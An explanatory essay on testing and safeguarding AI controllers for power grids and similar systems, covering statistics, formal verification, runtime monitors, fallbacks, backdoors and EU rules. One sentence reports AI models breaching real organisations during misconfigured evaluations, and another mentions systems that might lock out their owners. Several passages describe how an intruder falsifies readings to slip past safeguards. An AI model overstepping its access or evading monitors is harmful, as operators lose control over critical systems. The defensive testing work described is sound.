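The choice of measure also affects how results are interpreted. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) tested a controller on the 14-substation grid against several programs that disturb it. With one of these programs, the controller's reward per action rose to more than 120 per cent of its undisturbed level, which the paper takes as a sign of resilience. But average reward per action can also rise because the controller acts less often. The smallest safety margin during the run would be harder to misinterpret.

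Some developers train controllers against an opponent. In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025), controllers trained this way earned lower rewards during training, but their results varied less between runs. This consistency was against a familiar opponent, so it does not show how the controllers would cope with a new one.

*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) shows how large that difference can be in a simulated wind farm. Its controllers steer the turbines to increase the farm's total output, while a learned adversary falsifies their sensor readings. The researchers paired the strongest controllers and adversaries from several training methods. The best controller, trained with a method named Arms Race, produced 8 per cent more power than the baseline even in its worst pairing.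 Two other controllers lost 32 and 39 per cent of the power in their worst pairings. Against one controller, the adversary set the back turbine's power reading to zero, which a human tester could easily have tried.

*ROAM* (2026) presents a learned defence that keeps changing a smart grid's configuration so that an intruder's knowledge goes out of date. In the stress test, the attacker sees the same grid states as the defender and the defender's latest action, and the two take turns to learn. Few intruders would know that much, so a defence that withstood this attacker would probably withstand weaker ones too.

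All these tests took place in simulation, mostly on small grids. The results support testing a load-shedding network against several opponents, including some that were not used in its training, but the figures cannot be used to predict how such a network would perform on a real grid.

### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator can produce failures that would never happen in reality. In one simulated near collision, Lee and colleagues doubted that the aircraft could have reached their starting positions. In others, a simulated pilot suddenly dived or climbed towards a nearby aircraft. Real pilots would be less likely to do this because ACAS X warns them of nearby traffic before it issues an advisory. The simulator left out these warnings.

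Failures that a simulator cannot produce are harder to notice. The simulated aircraft had perfect sensors, so the search could not find a near collision caused by a wrong reading. The simulated pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, unlike many of the real pilots in the radar studies. The grid example has the same weakness if the simulator's breakers open instantly. The controller then stops after six orders, and no search over faults or demand will produce the other three orders.

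The tester can reduce this risk by treating uncertain properties of the simulator as disturbances. If engineers know only that an order takes effect after 0.05 to 0.4 seconds, the search should be able to use any delay in that range. The tester can also replay recorded events and compare the simulated frequency with the measured one. If they differ by up to 0.2 hertz, a simulated pass with a margin of 0.1 hertz is not reliable.

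Any suspected failure should be reproducible, so that engineers can repeat it on a better simulator or on real equipment. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that the driving simulator CARLA does not fully allow this, because other vehicles turn at random at junctions and the tester cannot control which way they turn.

Real-world tests can check a simulator's assumptions, but they seldom repeat its most dangerous cases. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that test pilots fly only a small number of scripted encounters, in which the aircraft can stay safely apart throughout. Once a system is mature, ordinary airline pilots try it in normal operations. For ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS directly, this stage lasted nine months and covered flights across the United States. These flights can show how pilots react and how often the system gives needless alarms, but near collisions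 are too rare for nine months of flying to provide much evidence about them.

### From the simulator to the plant

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend a similar progression for AI in operational technology. They advise operators to begin on equipment built for testing, where simple simulations let them repeat tests quickly. Operators should then move to more realistic systems outside production, including hardware in the loop, which connects the real controller to a simulator that imitates the rest of the plant in real time. They should continue in production only after sufficient testing on those systems.

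| Stage | What is real | What it could reveal about the grid controller |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | The trained network | Sequences of events that lead to too much or too little load shedding |
| Hardware in the loop | The controller, its connections and perhaps a circuit breaker | Actual delays, lost messages and wrong units |
| Production | The whole grid | Conditions that the simulator left out |

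The guidance does not define "sufficient", so the operator has to set its own criteria in advance, such as a minimum margin that every simulated run must keep.

The agencies add that virtual controllers, which imitate the hardware in software, can speed up testing when physical effects do not matter. Such controllers would suit a test of message formats but could easily miss the nine orders, which result from a physical delay. The agencies also warn against exposing production data in test environments. Testers who replay recorded events should protect those records, because an intruder could use them to train a surrogate model.

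A component that can act on networks needs an isolated test environment, because a configuration error can turn a test into a real attack. The AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026.

In production, the grid operator might first let the controller receive live readings but send its orders only to a log. This is safe and shows how the network responds to real data, but the logged orders disconnect nothing, so they don't affect the next readings. Engineers therefore cannot see whether the controller would have stopped after six orders or continued to nine. They have to test this with hardware in the loop before the controller gets access to the breakers.

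## What does a clean test result prove, and for how long?

Suppose the grid controller has passed every stage up to hardware in the loop, and issues no wrong orders in a final run of 100,000 randomly chosen events. The operator still needs to know how often the controller could fail in service.

### How 100,000 clean tests allow 26 failures a day

Let *p* be the probability that the network fails on a randomly chosen event. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p* and *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

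(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. If the failure rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than one run in 20 would be clean, so the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is at most 3/*n*.

After 100,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.00003. The network issues 864,000 orders a day, so the tests cannot rule out up to about 26 wrong orders a day, though the actual number may be zero. To lower the limit to one failure a year, the tester would need about 950 million clean tests, which is about as many orders as the network issues in three years.

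The calculation also requires independent tests. Readings taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so 100,000 consecutive readings, which cover less than three hours, may count as only a few independent tests.

Counting all orders together can also hide how the controller handles the important ones, because nearly all orders are to disconnect nothing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider the probability of failure on demand a suitable measure for a safety system that acts only when something else has gone wrong. If the controller handles 3,000 independent simulated emergencies correctly, it fails in at most one emergency in 1,000, at the same level of confidence. With ten emergencies a year, it would fail at most once a century on average. The operator would have to test separately for needless disconnections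 on a healthy grid.

### Failure rates too low to measure

Some critical systems must meet far stricter requirements. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement has a mean time to failure of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. A tester running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

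The wait is shorter for systems that make fewer decisions per mission, because there are fewer to test. The table is based on the assumption that each test takes a tenth of a second.

| Decisions made in service | Average time until a test fails |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli call these figures optimistic because slower systems usually need more computing time for each decision. Checking an answer can also take much longer than producing it.

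Faster computers have since removed part of the obstacle. Under the requirement, the grid network may fail only once in about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ orders, so at ten orders a second the tester needs roughly 10¹⁵ clean tests. A data centre that ran the network a billion times a second would finish in less than two weeks. But no grid operator has the 10¹⁵ realistic, independent events that the tester would also need, or an oracle that could judge every order.

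Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer has no other information and the system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After one clean year, the chance of a second is therefore only 50 per cent, and the chance of nine more is 10 per cent. Someone who already had good reason to trust the system could be more confident, but such reasons are hard to find. If a vendor's last eight controllers all met the requirement, a similar formula gives a probability of 9/10 that the next one will too. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in some important way.

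Correcting faults as they appear improves reliability less and less. In one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The most frequent faults show up first, so the ones that remain are rare. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

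According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its most demanding level, with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### Tests that resemble operation

The limit of 3/*n* holds only for the kind of events the tester sampled. If those events all came from summer, the limit does not cover winter.

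*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023), a position paper on European AI regulation, sets out what a valid test requires. Engineers must describe the application precisely enough for an independent expert to draw random cases from it, set minimum performance requirements based on the risks, and then test on independent random samples. For the grid network, the description would cover the types of meter, the seasons, the range of demand and the equipment that might be out of service.

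Developers must not know the test cases or use them in training. Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification because details of a commercially important test would eventually influence training.

The limit also does not cover an attacker, who picks readings that make the attack succeed, however rare those readings are in normal operation. Nessler and colleagues treat defences against malicious attacks as a requirement secondary to statistical quality, but a grid operator needs evidence on both.

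The tester can still use the 3/*n* rule to estimate how often a particular attack could succeed. Suppose the tester starts the same directed search from 300 randomly chosen emergencies and never finds false readings that stop the disconnection. With 95 per cent confidence, this search succeeds in at most 1 per cent of such emergencies. The figure applies only to that search, with the same number of queries and the same exposed meters, and a better search could succeed in all 300 emergencies.

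### How much has the fuzzer not yet seen?

A tester who has found failures may want to know whether it is worth looking for more. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts a method from ecology to answer this. Biologists who catch insects in a rainforest use the rare species they have caught to estimate how many they have missed. A tester can treat each kind of failure as a species.

Suppose 200,000 tests of the grid network reveal 12 kinds of failure, four of which occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind is

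*f*₁ / *n* = 4 / 200,000 = 1 in 50,000

where *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why, set one of the 200,000 tests aside and ask whether it revealed a kind of failure that the others had not. This is true of exactly four tests, so their share is a reasonable guess for the next one.

If testing finds no failures, the tester can count kinds of behaviour instead. Böhme ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on a software library that reads images and counted the different paths the inputs took through the code.

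| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tested | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |

No input crashed the program. A crash would have counted as a new kind of behaviour, so one can be no more likely than new behaviour in general. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore treats the estimated probability of new behaviour as an upper limit on the chance that the next generated input will expose an error.

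The 3/*n* rule would give a limit about 150 times lower after 12 hours, because it counts only failures, not harmless new behaviour. But the rule assumes that tests are independent, and AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that produced new behaviour. This can also distort the Good–Turing estimate, although in trials on six programs Böhme found the estimates became more accurate as testing continued.

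A related formula estimates the total number of paths as the number already found plus *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₂ is the number found exactly twice. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, 70 of them twice, for an estimated total of about 6,370. After a week it had found 5,392, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. The early estimate was about 18 per cent too high, which is accurate enough to decide whether to continue testing but not to certify a controller.

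These estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate from its seeds and mutations. If the fuzzer never freezes a sensor reading, the estimates do not cover failures that only a frozen reading can cause.

Another problem with neural networks is that someone has to decide what counts as a kind of behaviour. If the tester sees only "disconnect" and "do nothing", each will soon have occurred thousands of times. *f*₁ and the estimated chance of anything new are then both zero, even if the network often gives the wrong order. Recording the oracle's verdict with each order solves this only if the oracle recognises the mistakes.

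### Proving a property for every input in a region

Formal verification avoids sampling. For example, a hypothetical controller orders 0.5 · max(0, *x* − 40) − 0.4 · max(0, *x* − 90) megawatts to be disconnected when a line's loading is *x* per cent. The operator wants a proof that it sheds at least 25 megawatts at every loading from 95 to 100 per cent.

Over this range, the first term lies between 27.5 and 30 and the second subtracts between 2 and 4, so the result cannot be lower than 27.5 − 4 = 23.5. This bound is too low to prove the requirement because it combines the smallest first term, at a loading of 95, with the largest second term, at a loading of 100. A verifier can split the range into five parts of one percentage point each and repeat the calculation for each part. The lowest of the five bounds, for loadings from 95 to 96, is 27.5 − 2.4 = 25.1. The requirement therefore holds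 for every loading in the range, including those nobody has tested.

Reluplex, a solver that Katz and colleagues presented in 2017, was an early milestone. They applied it to ACAS Xu, the neural collision avoidance system that MDPFuzz later tested. Each ACAS Xu network has only five inputs and 300 neurons. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The competition now includes 186 of these checks, each with a time limit of 116 seconds.

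The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, also calculates bounds and splits the problem where they are too loose. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. The largest network had 138 million parameters. Another set of tasks used networks that predict generator settings for power grids. These networks had up to 402 inputs, about as many as the load-shedding network. The tools had to check whether the predictions could break limits, such as those on voltage and line flow, by more than a tolerance.

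This 94 per cent success rate may not carry over to the properties an operator wants to prove, because participants propose the tasks and can adjust their difficulty. Some tasks for the largest network change only one pixel. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, tried α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that he had trained specifically to make proofs possible. One classified 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly, but the tool could prove for only 66 per cent that small changes to the image would not change the answer. Across all six classifiers, 5 per cent of 60,000 checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

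The competition also allows a rough comparison with black-box testing. SobolBox, a black-box tool that searches for violations near each network's most extreme outputs, solved 559 of the 1,794 tasks in the sets it entered. The winner left only 209 tasks unsolved in the whole track, so it must have solved at least 1,585 of the same tasks. The winner's access to the weights does not explain the entire gap, because SobolBox is one developer's project and ran without a graphics processor. When SobolBox reports that a property holds, it has only failed to find a violation, and its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound".

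A proof also covers deliberate attacks, because it applies to every input in the region, however unlikely. Suppose an intruder controls six meters. The tester fixes the other 394 readings at their values from a recorded emergency and uses the verifier to check whether any permitted values of the six could prevent the disconnection. If it proves that none could, the intruder cannot succeed in that emergency by falsifying those readings. If it proves this for 1,000 randomly chosen emergencies, then by the 3/*n* rule such an attack is possible in at most 0.3 per cent of similar emergencies.

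Verification needs the weights, so an operator without them would have to rely on the vendor to run it. It also needs a precise requirement. A tool can check whether the controller sheds at least 25 megawatts, but not whether 25 is the right amount. Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof applies to a formal description of the product, not the real product. A proof about the controller would be worthless if the meter sent the loading as a fraction instead of a percentage.

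The tools make mistakes too. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or omitted a required counterexample. The winner did so once, and Agate, an unfinished new tool with a late bug, did so 955 times. Rounding can also change the verdict when an output is extremely close to a limit. An operator should therefore ask for a proof with some margin and for a second tool to confirm it.

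*On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems* (Khedher, Awadid and colleagues, 2024) recommends that companies try formal verification first, use adversarial attacks where the model or its data are too complex, and strengthen the model if the attacks succeed. For the grid network, the operator could use formal verification for the few requirements that engineers can state exactly, such as never disconnecting a hospital on a healthy grid, and adversarial attacks for the rest.

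### A model that keeps learning

All these results describe one particular set of weights. *Controllable AI* (Kieseberg, Weippl and colleagues, 2023) argues that penetration testing and many similar approaches become "moot" when a model keeps changing, especially with reinforcement learning. At that point it cites the 2020 article that proposed such tests, which Kieseberg co-wrote.

They give two reasons. First, fuzzing may change the model under test. A controller that learns from every event would also learn from 100,000 absurd ones, so the tester would damage it and learn only that bad training data produces bad output. Second, the model changes by itself, so the one in service tomorrow differs unpredictably from the one tested today. They add that with large amounts of data, even keeping track of versions becomes a "management nightmare".

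The objection applies to models that learn during operation, and not every model trained by reinforcement learning does. The operator could train the load-shedding network in simulation and fix its weights before installing it. The test results would then remain valid for those weights until the operator retrains the network.

If a controller keeps learning, the tester can work on a frozen copy that is cut off from the live system, so fuzzing cannot harm the original. To test for poisoning, the tester can switch learning back on in the copy and delete the copy afterwards.

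Versioning deals with the second reason. The live controller keeps running version 12 while a separate copy learns from new events and becomes version 13. The operator stores the new version's weights with a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if any weight does, and attaches the test report to that fingerprint. Version 13 takes over only after passing its own tests.

Clean results for one version of an AI component do not count towards the next, since retraining can change every weight at once. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a small correction can introduce a new fault, that there is no limit on how much worse this can make the system, and that confidence returns only after a long time without failures.

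How often the controller can change therefore depends on how long its tests take. At 1,000 events a second, 100,000 single-order tests take less than two minutes. But 3,000 simulated emergencies of 20 seconds each take almost 17 hours on hardware that runs in real time, so an operator with one test bench could not release a new version every night.

Frequent releases also weaken the statistical evidence. A version whose true failure rate is 3/*n* has a 5 per cent chance of passing *n* tests by luck. If the operator tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Each version also needs fresh random events, for the reason Nessler and colleagues give against fixed test sets. The operator should retest events that caused earlier failures, but must not count them in the random sample.

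Versioning does not work if the controller is useful only because it adapts within minutes, since no version would last long enough to test. Butler and Finelli note that when the failure probability changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which takes even more tests. Testers could instead test the learning process itself by simulating 300 separate months of operation, letting the controller learn throughout, and counting each month as one test. If none contains a failure, at most 1 per cent of similar months should contain one. This result does not cover an intruder who poisons the data in a way the simulation left out.

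### When to test again

A clean test result can become outdated even if the neural network's weights stay fixed, because the result also depends on the grid, the equipment and the attacker.

| Change | What is no longer certain | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | All results for the network | All tests of the network, with fresh random events |
| New meter or meter software | Which readings can reach the network | Tests with faulty values, and attacks on the affected readings |
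| New power line or a lasting change in demand | Whether the test events resemble operation | Random tests and simulations of the new grid |
| Looser input filter | Whether the network ever handled the readings it now receives | Tests of the whole controller |
| Stolen weights or a better attack method | Whether an attacker would still fail | Directed searches; the failure rate in normal operation still holds |

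These triggers work only if somebody notices the change. A supplier may update a meter's software without telling the operator. Demand may shift as households install solar panels, but too little in any one month to raise an alarm. Comparing current readings with the original test events, instead of with last month's readings, would reveal this slow shift.

Repeating the tests also does little against a fault they cannot reveal. A network with a hidden backdoor, for example, can pass the same random tests every year. Kieseberg and colleagues concluded that operators should trust no AI system and should prepare to detect a malfunction and regain control.

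## What protects the system when testing has missed a fault?

A runtime safeguard is a separate mechanism that checks or overrides the AI component during operation. When decisions are too fast for human approval, the safeguard has to work automatically. It can check the readings the AI component receives, the commands it issues, or the state of the grid afterwards, and it can hand control to a simpler system.

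### One bad order and four checks

The section on extreme values described an invented controller trained on two parallel power lines whose loadings never differed by more than 5 percentage points. If a fault disconnects one line while the other is fully loaded, the controller orders 206 megawatts disconnected instead of 26. Suppose testing missed this combination and it occurs in service. On a small grid where each megawatt of imbalance changes the frequency by 0.005 hertz per second, the 180 surplus megawatts would push the frequency from 50 hertz to its upper limit of 51.5 in 1.7 seconds. The safeguard therefore has to stop the order before it reaches the circuit breakers.

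Limits on the inputs do not help here, because both loadings are within the permitted range. Comparing the two lines does not help either, because that check has to accept the loadings seen in a genuine outage.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares the readings with the training data as a whole. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

*D*(**x**) = √[(**x** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)]

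where **μ** contains the average of each reading in the training data and Σ describes how the readings vary together. Suppose both loadings averaged 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 20, while the difference between them had a standard deviation of only 2. Readings of 100 and 98 then have a distance of about 2.6. For 100 and 0 the distance is 50, although each reading on its own is only 2.5 standard deviations from its average. If the operator has set the alarm at 6, the detector objects.

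A second model can also help catch a bad output. Kieseberg and colleagues suggest training a "corrective model" on a different but largely redundant data set, perhaps with less data or simpler features, and using its output to set bounds for the main model. If the grid network was trained on logged events, the second model could be a decision tree trained on simulated faults, including faults that put a line out of service. Suppose the decision tree's output is 30 megawatts and the operator accepts differences of up to 40. The grid network's output differs by 176 megawatts, far more than the operator accepts.

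The last check is a fixed limit on the output. The operator has set it at 250 megawatts because a severe emergency may require that much, so the limit allows the order for 206 megawatts.

| Step | Result | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the inputs | Pass | 1 millisecond |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Alarm: distance of 50, limit of 6 | 2 milliseconds |
| Second model | Alarm: 30 megawatts instead of 206 | 10 milliseconds |
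| Limit on the output | Pass | 1 millisecond |
| Simple fallback controller | Orders 30 megawatts | 1 millisecond |

The invented times for the checks add up to 15 milliseconds, a tenth of the 150 milliseconds that ENTSO-E gives as an example limit for clearing a fault. If the grid were 60 megawatts short of power, the frequency would fall by less than 0.005 hertz during the checks, but by 3 hertz if the system waited ten seconds for an engineer to reply.

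### Switching to a simpler controller

The fallback in the last row follows a design called Simplex, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. A Simplex system has a complex controller that performs well, a simple one that engineers can verify, and a switch that selects which one is in control. Engineers have to prove that the simple controller and the switch work, but need not prove anything about the complex controller.

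The switch has to act while the simple controller can still rescue the system. Suppose the grid is short of power and the network wrongly does nothing. None of its orders looks excessive, so the switch has to watch the frequency itself. The simple controller works out the shortage from the rate of fall. A fall of 1.5 hertz per second, for example, means a shortage of 1.5/0.005 = 300 megawatts, which the controller disconnects in one step. To keep the frequency above *F*_min, the switch must act no later than at

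*F*_switch = *F*_min + 0.005 · *P* · (*t*_check + *t*_act)

where *P* is the largest shortage the operator plans for, *t*_check the time between checks and *t*_act the delay before an order takes effect. With a lower limit of 47.5 hertz, a check every 0.1 seconds and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the results are as follows.

| Largest planned shortage | Latest frequency for the switch |
|---|---|
| 60 MW | 47.62 Hz |
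| 300 MW | 48.10 Hz |
| 750 MW | 49.00 Hz |

Planning for larger shortages leaves the network a smaller frequency range in which to act. If the network only starts to disconnect customers at 49.0 hertz, an operator who plans for a shortage of 750 megawatts has to switch away from it at that same frequency. The network would then never disconnect anyone, so it would be of no use to the operator.

The guarantee also depends on the measured delays being accurate. If orders took 0.5 seconds to take effect instead of 0.3, a switch at 48.10 hertz would let a 300-megawatt shortage lower the frequency to 47.2 hertz, below the limit. Hardware-in-the-loop tests are a good way to find such errors, since they don't show up in the formula.

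The operator must also decide when to return control to the network. If control returns as soon as the alarm stops, the two controllers may alternate several times a second. A simple remedy is to wait until every check has passed for, say, ten minutes.

### False alarms and needless shutdowns

Suppose each of the four checks wrongly objects to one order in a million, and their mistakes never coincide. With 864,000 orders a day, the grid would switch to the fallback needlessly about 3.5 times a day. Limiting this to one a year would require each check to make at most one mistake in about 1.3 billion orders.

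The operator could require two alarms before switching, which would still have caught the order for 206 megawatts but would miss any fault that only one check can detect. Holding a suspicious order for two more cycles to see whether the alarm persists would filter out brief sensor glitches. It would also add a delay of 0.2 seconds, during which the frequency of a grid that is 60 megawatts short would fall by 0.06 hertz.

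The US data showed that even TCAS, a safeguard with a long record, often issues advisories to aircraft that are already safely separated. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs also make mistakes, as the automated validators of generated images did. A grid detector may have an easier task, because physical laws relate the grid's readings to one another, but a real emergency could still set off a false alarm just when the network's output would be most useful.

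The evidence for simple checks is better, since Hutchison and colleagues judged that such checks would have prevented most of the bugs in robots and vehicles. However, they made this judgement in hindsight and did not measure how often the same checks would have stopped a machine that was working properly.

The consequences of a false alarm depend on the fallback. The grid's simple controller issues no commands when the grid is healthy, so customers would not notice a needless switch to it. A chemical plant that shuts down on every alarm loses production each time, and restarting it may be hazardous. An aircraft cannot shut down in flight, so it needs a fallback that can keep it flying.

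### Why testers must attack the safeguards

An intruder who knows about the safeguards will look for false readings that make the network err without setting off an alarm. For example, both lines might be in service and fully loaded, with the intruder able to falsify the second line's meter and no safeguard comparing the two lines directly. Once the readings differ by more than 10 percentage points, the controller adds 2 megawatts to its order for each further point. If the detector raises an alarm at a distance of 6, the intruder can report a loading of 89 per cent, which adds only 2 megawatts. If the operator had raised the alarm level to 20 to avoid false alarms, the intruder could report about 60 per cent and add almost 60 megawatts.

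The second model limits this attack. It still orders 30 megawatts, and an alarm sounds if the network's order differs from that by more than 40. The intruder therefore can't raise the order above 70 megawatts, 44 more than the correct 26, without triggering the alarm. A tester who attacked only the network would report a possible error of 180 megawatts or more, and one who attacked each safeguard separately might miss readings that pass them all. Testers should therefore search for the most harmful order that passes every check.

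The second model offers less protection if it resembles the first. Transfer attacks work because similar networks share weaknesses, so a second neural network trained in the same way as the first may make the same mistake. Different training data and a different type of model should help. But two models that rely on the same falsified meter can still both be wrong, so the safest second model also uses other instruments.

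Sánchez Collado's experiments with intrusion detectors showed that learned detectors have weak points of their own. An operator who installs one to protect the grid network adds a second component that needs the same tests.

An intruder may also want to set off the alarm. By reporting a loading of zero for the second line in every cycle, they can keep the grid on its fallback for as long as the meter remains compromised. This does little harm if the fallback is the simple controller, which disconnects 30 megawatts when 26 would be enough. But if the operator's fallback is to shut down a plant, one falsified meter would be enough to stop production. A tester should hold the system in fallback and then attack the fallback too.

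The switch also needs an ordinary penetration test. A tester can check whether an intruder who has broken into the network's computer can disable the switch, and what happens if a flood of messages prevents the second model from answering within its 10-millisecond limit. A missing answer should count as an alarm, because otherwise an intruder could bypass the check by slowing it down.

### Controllable AI

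Kieseberg and colleagues centred their 2023 proposal, Controllable AI, on safeguards of this kind. They present it as an alternative to "trustworthy AI", the term that the European Commission's expert group and NIST use for systems that meet long lists of requirements, including transparency and, in NIST's version, explainability. They doubt that developers will accept less powerful models in return for explanations, because companies and nations compete. They themselves would not want to give up ten percentage points of accuracy in a system that detects cancer.

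According to an article by Kieseberg, Tjoa and Holzinger in *ERCIM News*, controllable AI has only two requirements. Operators need controls that detect when a system deviates too far from its intended or typical behaviour, and they need a way to recalibrate it or shut it down when that happens. The article compares this with human digestion. Most people do not understand how it works, but they notice quickly when something has gone badly wrong.

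Several of the proposed techniques match the checks in the grid example. Sanity checks set limits on plausible results, and the corrective model adjusts those limits to the situation. The 2023 paper's "divine rules" overrule a decision and trigger a warning, as a rule against disconnecting hospitals would. Developers can also include these rules in the reward during reinforcement learning, so that the model learns to avoid forbidden decisions. A rule outside the network is safer, because an attacker may find readings that still lead the trained model to a forbidden decision.

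Other measures help engineers find the cause of a failure. Kieseberg and colleagues want operators to record which decisions came from the AI, where other processes interfered, and which data the model had learned from at the time. After the order for 206 megawatts, such a record would show that the training data contained no case with one line out of service.

The proposal depends on recognising a malfunction, which brings back the oracle problem. A check that could identify every wrong order would have to compute the right one, and could then replace the network. In practice the checks detect large errors and miss small ones. The second model would stop an order for 206 megawatts but accept one for 60, even though 26 would be enough.

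Kieseberg and colleagues also assume that opaque models are worth their extra risk, an assumption that Cynthia Rudin's argument for readable models casts doubt on. They present their 2023 paper as a starting point for discussion. It reports no experiments, and they call for case studies to find out which techniques work and where those techniques fail.

### Backdoors built in on purpose

The most controversial technique in the paper is a "destructive backdoor", a hidden way to shut an AI system off completely. Kieseberg and colleagues have mainly military systems in mind, especially those that strengthen their own defences and might lock out their owners as a result. The backdoor would usually be in the program code but could include parts of the model. A related idea, the "logic bomb", automatically resets the model or shuts down the whole system when a certain event occurs inside it, such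 as a decision that conflicts with ethical values.

The paper itself acknowledges that such a backdoor directly violates the security principles of trustworthy AI, and that most researchers in IT security would consider it a weakness even if its developers call it a feature. A backdoor works for anyone who finds it. If the grid network shut down whenever six readings took certain values, an intruder who learned those values could switch off the protection just before causing a fault. An auditor who discovered the trigger in the weights could not tell whether the vendor or a saboteur had put it there.

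For a grid operator, a switch between the network and the circuit breakers is a better option than a hidden backdoor. The switch can cut off the network's commands and connect the simple controller, whatever the network does. The operator can document it, restrict who may use it, and include it in penetration tests. An intruder might still reach the switch, but the operator would know where to look. A hidden backdoor makes more sense for a machine that its owners may be unable to reach or reconnect, though they would still have to weigh its benefit against the risk that an enemy finds it.

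### What the law requires

The EU AI Act is the binding law that applies most directly to these systems. It treats AI used as a safety component in managing critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, as high-risk, so it would probably cover the load-shedding network. For cars and aircraft, it leaves most requirements to the laws on those products. The duties for critical infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

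Article 9 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to test high-risk systems against predefined measures and thresholds before they go on the market. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively and, where appropriate, bring them to a halt in a safe state. For a grid controller, that could mean switching to a simple controller.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 15*, a summary without legal force, mentions data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that providers should take measures to prevent. According to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the article also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and allows them to achieve this through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. A fallback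 controller is therefore one way to meet the requirement, but it is not compulsory.

None of these articles explicitly requires adversarial testing for high-risk systems. Article 55 of the Act does use the term, but for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, such as the largest language models. A provider of a grid controller could hardly show that its defences against adversarial examples work without testing them against some, but the Act does not specify how many to try, what kind, or how much access testers should have to the model's weights. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55.

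### What the standards add

A European standard may fill part of this gap. CEN/CLC/JTC 21, the joint AI committee of two European standards bodies, drafted *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282) to support the cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15. The draft includes adversarial testing, assumptions about what the attacker knows, red-team testing (in which testers act as the attacker), acceptance criteria, and events that should trigger new tests.

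The committee submitted the draft for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027, and the text may still change. If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, providers can use other measures if they justify this in their documentation. The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so a provider that follows it could still have a meter that uses its factory password.

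ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) on 8 December 2025. The standard requires ("shall") that systems be designed to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure, and that they undergo security testing before release and before deployment. It only recommends ("should") using independent testers and being able to restore a known good state. An operator could therefore conform without having outsiders test its controller.

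The word "shall" in the ETSI standard binds only those who have agreed to follow the standard. Estonia's catalogue entry for it lists no associated directive or regulation, although a customer can make the standard binding through a contract.

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC published guidance that is also voluntary but more specific about fallback. They advise owners to set thresholds at which operational technology returns to a system without AI, for example when the AI's performance drops too low. They also advise owners to update their safety procedures to cover the new ways the AI can fail and how to bypass or replace it. The agencies recommend red teaming in an example about predictive maintenance, where the AI only reads data. They warn that current international standards for AI suit office and business computing better than industrial equipment.

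| Document | Is it binding? | Does it require adversarial testing? |
|---|---|---|
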